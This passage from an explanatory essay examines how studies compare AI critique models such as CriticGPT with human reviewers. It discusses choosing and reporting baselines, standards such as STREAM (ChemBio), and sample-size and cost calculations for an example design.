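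Supervised sessions are the most reliable option. Critics could work on a computer that blocks chatbots and records the screen but still lets them run code and read a saved copy of the manuals, so they would keep most of their normal tools. These sessions cost more, though, and busy experts may refuse to take part. An ordinary search engine would also show critics AI-written summaries, which is one reason Nori and colleagues banned search altogether.

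### Is an expert without AI still a realistic baseline?

Judged by the access they normally have, the humans and the model often did not have the same tools and information. More than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice, according to the medical publisher JMIR. ICLR doesn't forbid reviewers to use language models, but it holds them responsible for what they post, including any errors that come from a model. A company that wants to know whether a model could replace its reviewers should compare the model's work with what those reviewers produce now, with whatever AI help they use. If the study declares that help, readers will know that the baseline is a person using a model.

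The unaided expert is still the right baseline for claims about human skill. It is also the right baseline for developers, who collect human feedback partly to catch their models' mistakes. A reviewer who relies on the same model may miss the same bugs, so developers need to know how many bugs people would catch without it.

Critiques written without AI help are becoming harder to find. OpenAI's labelers in the 2022 study and the reviewers of the oldest papers in Kim and colleagues' collection wrote theirs before ChatGPT existed. Old reviews are a cheap source of purely human criticism, but if they are public, newer models may have trained on them. New reviews avoid that problem, but researchers have to make sure that people wrote them.

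## Which baseline fits which claim, and what should a study report?

Whether contractors are the right baseline depends on the claim. Researchers should therefore decide what they want to claim before they hire anyone, and then report enough about the people they hired for readers to check whether they suit that claim.

### Four claims and the people they need

| Claim | People | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
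| The model would improve our review process | The reviewers who do the work now | Their present time, pay, instructions and tools, including any AI help |
| The model equals professionals | A sample of professionals large enough to show how much they vary | The time and tools they normally have |
| The model exceeds the best human criticism available | Specialists chosen for measured skill, preferably working as a group | Ample time, strong incentives and practice |
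| The model gives more for the money | The reviewers who offer the best value | The same budget for both sides, including the reader's time |

A company that wants to improve its own process doesn't need a strong baseline. If its reviewers are rushed, a model that beats them is an improvement, though giving them another half hour might help more. The company also has to decide whether the model will replace the reviewers or help them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on contests between a person and a model, each working alone. They would keep such contests for quick screening, but they want tests of what people achieve with a system before it is deployed. If a company's reviewers will see the model's comments, the useful comparison is between reviewers with and without the model.

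The claim that a model equals professionals is harder to test because professionals differ so much. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest reporting the percentage of people in the sample that the system outperforms. Suppose ten professionals find 35%, 40%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of the flaws, and a model finds 62%. The model beats the professionals' average of 57.5%, but four of the ten beat the model, which an employer who can choose whom to hire needs to know.

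Failing to find a difference doesn't establish equality, because a small study can miss a large gap. Researchers who want to claim equality should say in advance how big a gap they would ignore, such as five percentage points, and then collect enough critiques to rule out a bigger one.

Jaffe and Sherburn's expert baseline for AI research tasks is a useful example for claims about the best human criticism available. They recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, many from leading laboratories and universities. Before the test, they paid each person to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, which is far more preparation than most human critics get. At least two people then attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. But with 24 people and eight tasks, the baseline is the best of about three specialists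 working alone, and a larger group might have done better.

The same study shows why claims about cost should be tested separately. People and models had equal computing budgets for their experiments, but the best model's runs cost far less overall. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the model might do substantially better if its total budget matched the cost of the experts.

Some human scores were meant only to show that people could solve the tasks, not to support any of these claims. Kang and colleagues point out that this was true of the published scores they could not reproduce, including the 98.95% on V\*. A few careful people are enough to show that a task can be solved, but it is a mistake to read their score as the level that people normally reach.

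### Did OpenAI choose the right people for CriticGPT?

The contractors were the right baseline for deciding whether to use CriticGPT to improve ChatGPT's training data. They produced that data, so OpenAI needed to know whether CriticGPT would catch bugs they missed. Senior engineers would have been a stronger baseline, but their scores would have mattered for this decision only if OpenAI was considering hiring them.

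The result that best fits this purpose is the comparison between contractors with and without CriticGPT's help, rather than the headline comparison between CriticGPT and the contractors. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques when they started from CriticGPT's draft. The contractors often deleted its comments, and less often added their own.

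McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would be to train one model with the critic's help and another without it, then compare the code the two models write. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong if the critic introduces consistent errors. The study therefore gives good evidence that CriticGPT helps contractors find bugs, but it doesn't test whether ChatGPT improves as a result.

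The paper's conclusion makes a much stronger claim, that "typical humans" working alone can no longer judge language models' answers consistently. It cites the models' strong performance on PhD-level science questions as evidence, not the experiments with contractors.

That evidence is about answering questions, and checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. McAleese and colleagues use this difference to explain why human feedback works. A person who could never have designed a proof or a program may still be able to follow it, or to run the program and see that it fails.

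The definition of "typical" also matters. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most people in such a sample presumably can't read Python, so they couldn't evaluate a first-year student's program either. By this definition, the claim is true for code, but was true long before language models existed.

If "typical humans" means people like ChatGPT's contractors, the study supports a version of the claim. These contractors missed many inserted bugs, and some answers that a contractor had rated flawless had serious problems. However, inconsistent evaluation isn't a sign that the work has become too advanced for people. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in medical papers written by people.

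A more accurate conclusion would be that experienced contractors, working alone for about fifty minutes, miss many bugs in short Python programs that CriticGPT catches. This is enough to justify giving them a critic. The paper's introduction raises the more serious possibility that even seasoned experts will soon be unable to judge models' answers reliably. Models have improved greatly since 2024, and this may now be true for some kinds of work. To find out, researchers would have to test specialists who have ample time and good tools.

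### What the standards ask for

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) give the most direct guidance in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to derive recommendations for designing, running and reporting a human baseline, then turned these into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly, even though claims of "super-human" performance are common.

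*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, cites several of their points. These include that samples are often too small, that researchers should calculate the sample size in advance, and that researchers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare.

In their audit, Kang and colleagues found that 28 of the 49 benchmark reports with a human score omitted the number of participants.

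*STREAM (ChemBio)*, whose authors consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, has two levels for each item.

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many took part, and their qualifications | How the researchers recruited them |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences between the human and model tests |
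| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | How the researchers motivated people, and how long they actually spent |

The standard illustrates these items with an imaginary study of 15 experts. They had eight hours, a limit the researchers chose after a pilot with three other experts, and could use the internet but not AI assistants. They earned $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50 to $200 for scores above certain levels. On average they spent 7.5 minutes on a question, and 14 of the 15 rated their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. This detail lets readers judge the baseline for themselves. They might notice, for example, that the largest bonus adds only an eighth to the $1,600 an expert earns for eight hours.

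*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that if researchers don't draw out people's best performance, the human baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. In weapons-related tests this mistake at least leads to caution, but in critique comparisons it makes the model look like a better critic than it is. A developer might then trust the model to check work that good human reviewers should still be checking.

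For that reason, studies of critiques should at minimum report incentives and time spent. They should also report two things that matter less for tests with fixed answers: how the flaws got into the work, and whether the judges could recognise real flaws that weren't on the list. McAleese and colleagues reported conditions fairly well, including the contractors' source and experience, the median time they spent and the tools they could use.

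Readers learn very little from the label "expert baseline" without such details. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find errors in long solutions to difficult problems. In one chart, the expert baseline for medical questions is a single clinician's performance. For two other sets of problems, it is how often OpenAI's o3, which had been given the labelled correct and flawed solutions, agreed with the solutions' authors about where the first error was. Recchia and colleagues explain this in the caption, but a reader who saw only the label would assume that all the bars measured the same thing.

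### Have reports improved?

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write the standard, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included a full description of how the developers had elicited the model's performance.

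One example from Reed and colleagues shows how much a human score can add. In its report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, so readers could see only that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three tests, and the difference on the other three was within the margin of error.

The same example shows the risk of borrowing a baseline. On a virology test, the experts had to pick every correct answer to a question, while Gemini had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues disclose this difference, which had a large effect on another model they discuss. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on an early version of the test in the easier format and 44% in the harder one. Kang and colleagues found a similar effect in people, whose accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower when they chose from a test's original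 answer options instead of just two.

Some newer studies describe their human baselines well. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark for AI agents, compared models with biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience. The researchers checked the biologists' CVs, gave them up to five hours per task, and paid them $200 for each task they finished. They also told the biologists not to use AI, then checked screenshots of their work and compared their answers with models' answers.

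These details also show readers that the flat fee per task is a weakness, because it rewards speed. A model that narrowly beat the average biologist might lose some of its lead if the biologists earned an hourly wage with a bonus for accuracy.

Pay is easy to report, but many researchers either don't pay extra for good work or don't mention doing so. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a survey of studies in which people make decisions with AI help, found that 41 of 88 papers mentioned base pay but no bonus.

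*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, uses the work of Wei and colleagues as its main reference on disclosing baselines. But citing a checklist is much easier than following it, and two other publications from 2026 give reasons to doubt that checklists are enough.

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the checklists that authors filled in for EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. The checklist already asks for the instructions participants received and how much they were paid. Authors who answer "no" to a question must explain why. In the main track, 44.9% of those explanations were poor or empty, and 6% of the checklists contained contradictions.

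In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) object that checklists are burdensome, duplicate work and have rarely caught on, although Reuel also co-wrote the checklist for human baselines. They instead propose software that collects published details automatically. When they applied it to about 100,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the results.

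Automatic collection would make baselines easier to compare, but it can't recover details that a paper omits, such as whether reviewers earned a flat fee or stopped after 25 minutes. It would help more if journals and conferences treated an unreported time limit or payment scheme as a reason to send a paper back. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, starts with a simpler requirement, that evaluators should state what their evaluation is for. A sentence such as "we compare the model with our current reviewers because we may give it to them" would prevent many misreadings.

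### An example design

Suppose researchers want to know whether contractors do worse than a model because they lack time, effort or knowledge. They prepare short Python programs and insert one bug into each. Contractors and specialists review the programs, with a limit of either 50 minutes or two hours. Half of each group earns an hourly wage, and the other half earns a lower wage plus a bonus for valid bugs, so that both schemes cost about the same, which makes eight groups in all. The model reviews the same programs.

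Each critique either finds the inserted bug or misses it, so a group's recall is the share of its critiques that find the bug. Say one group's true recall is 60% and another's is 70%. The researchers want 80% power, meaning that the study should have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A common approximation for the number of critiques in each group is

*16 × p(1 − p) / d²*

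where *p* is the average of the two recalls and *d* is the difference between them. Here that is

*16 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.1² = 364*

Detecting a gap of five points instead of ten would take about four times as many.

The costs below assume that contractors earn $40 an hour, specialists earn $150 an hour and everyone uses the full time. They leave out the judges' pay and the cost of inserting the bugs.

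| Group | Per critique | 364 critiques | 91 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, 50 minutes | $33 | $12,100 | $3,000 |
| Contractors, two hours | $80 | $29,100 | $7,300 |
| Specialists, 50 minutes | $125 | $45,500 | $11,400 |
| Specialists, two hours | $300 | $109,200 | $27,300 |

Each row stands for two groups, one with the bonus and one without. With 364 critiques in every group, the whole study costs about $392,000.

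The researchers can answer some of their questions for about $98,000, a quarter of that cost. With 91 critiques per group, the four groups of contractors have 364 in total, and so do the four groups of specialists. The researchers can therefore compare all contractors with all specialists, and reuse the same critiques to compare the two time limits and the two payment schemes.

The cheaper version is too small to show reliably whether a bonus helps contractors more than specialists. To detect a ten-point difference between the bonus's effect on contractors and its effect on specialists, the study needs the full 364 critiques in every group.

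### Using the same programs

Giving every group the same programs can reduce these numbers, because no group can then get easier bugs by chance. An easy bug raises every group's score, so its effect largely cancels out when the researchers compare the groups.

Suppose half the bugs are easy. Contractors find 85% of the easy bugs and 35% of the hard ones, and specialists find 95% and 45%. Overall recall is still 60% and 70%. The results of a contractor and a specialist on the same program then have a correlation of about 0.28, because both usually find the easy bugs and often miss the hard ones. The number of critiques needed in each group falls to roughly

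*364 × (1 − 0.28) ≈ 262*

which saves about $30,000 in a group of specialists with two hours each. The more the bugs vary in difficulty, the larger the saving.

Nobody should review the same program twice, because they would remember the bug. Kang and colleagues solved a similar problem with 96 versions of their test, so that each question appeared under every viewing condition but no participant answered it more than once.

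The researchers would also need suitable programs. *FindTheFlaws* has 1,266 vetted items based on Python problems. Its experts explained the mistakes in arguments about the programs, but the dataset records only whether each program is correct, not where the bugs are. Someone would still have to locate the bugs or insert new ones. The dataset is also public, so newer models may have trained on it.

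### Why 364 critiques are not 364 people

The calculation above assumes that the critiques are independent, but critiques by the same person aren't. A contractor who knows a library well will keep finding bugs in it, and one who reads carelessly will keep missing them. The tenth critique from the same person therefore provides less new information about contractors in general than the first critique from someone else.

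If each person writes *m* critiques, and two critiques by the same person have a correlation of *r*, then *n* critiques are worth only

*n / (1 + (m − 1)r)*

independent ones. Take *r* = 0.1. When 26 contractors write 14 critiques each, their 364 critiques are worth 364 / 2.3, or about 158. When 91 contractors write four each, the same number of critiques is worth 280. In both cases the study has less than the intended 80% power, but hiring more people helps a great deal. A single brilliant specialist could write all 364 critiques, and the study would then measure that specialist very precisely and reveal almost nothing about specialists in general.

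Researchers can use this dependence when they compare the two time limits. If each contractor reviews some programs in 50 minutes and others in two hours, differences in skill mostly cancel out, as the differences between programs did. This works less well for the bonus, because a contractor who has been looking for extra bugs may keep doing so after the bonus ends. Assigning different people to each payment scheme is safer.

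The analysis has to account for who wrote each critique, or it will make the results look more certain than they are. Recchia and colleagues made a similar adjustment when models judged several sentences from the same solution. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole groups of related answers instead of treating each answer as independent.

### Are good baselines too expensive?

Few researchers need the most expensive human baseline, which costs $109,200 and may seem a poor investment when a new model will appear in a few months. A company that wants to improve its present process can test its own contractors under their usual conditions for about $12,000 at the assumed rates. Researchers who can't afford specialists can still make a narrower claim, such as "better than our contractors" instead of "better than humans".

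*STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts high cost as a reason to omit a human baseline if the developers explain it. They can then compare the model with a stronger one, or ask a panel of experts what score would be impressive or worrying. The standard warns that comparing models only with one another can hide how capable they have all become.

Kulveit and colleagues, who argue for testing people and AI together, answer the same objection about cost by suggesting that researchers share testing platforms and save the most demanding tests for systems close to deployment. Both ideas would work for critiques. Several laboratories could pay for one set of specialist reviews, test early versions of their models on a small part of it, and keep the rest for a final comparison.

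They also suggest using AI models to stand in for people during early development, but concede current models probably don't reproduce human fatigue, biases or diversity well. That rules out simulated people as a human baseline for critiques, because fatigue and differences between reviewers are part of what researchers need to measure.

Human baselines usually stay useful longer than comparisons with other models, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, used one set of expert attempts to help place 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. If a study inserts bugs into programs, a new model can review the same programs later, and judges only have to check whether it found each bug. The researchers don't need to pay the specialists again, but they do need to keep the programs private, as Jaffe and Sherburn did with their tasks.

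How quickly a baseline goes out of date depends on the claim. Specialists working without AI will probably find about as many bugs next year as they do now, so their scores should stay useful. A company's current review process can change within months as its reviewers adopt new tools. The company would then have to measure it again, though this is also the cheapest baseline to repeat.

A baseline stops being informative once models are far ahead of it. Jaffe and Sherburn found that their measure recorded only how quickly a model reached the experts' best score, so it could no longer show how far the model had gone beyond that score. They added two older models as further reference points. A study of critiques has a similar problem when a model finds nearly every inserted bug. Researchers then need harder bugs and new human reviews of the programs that contain them.
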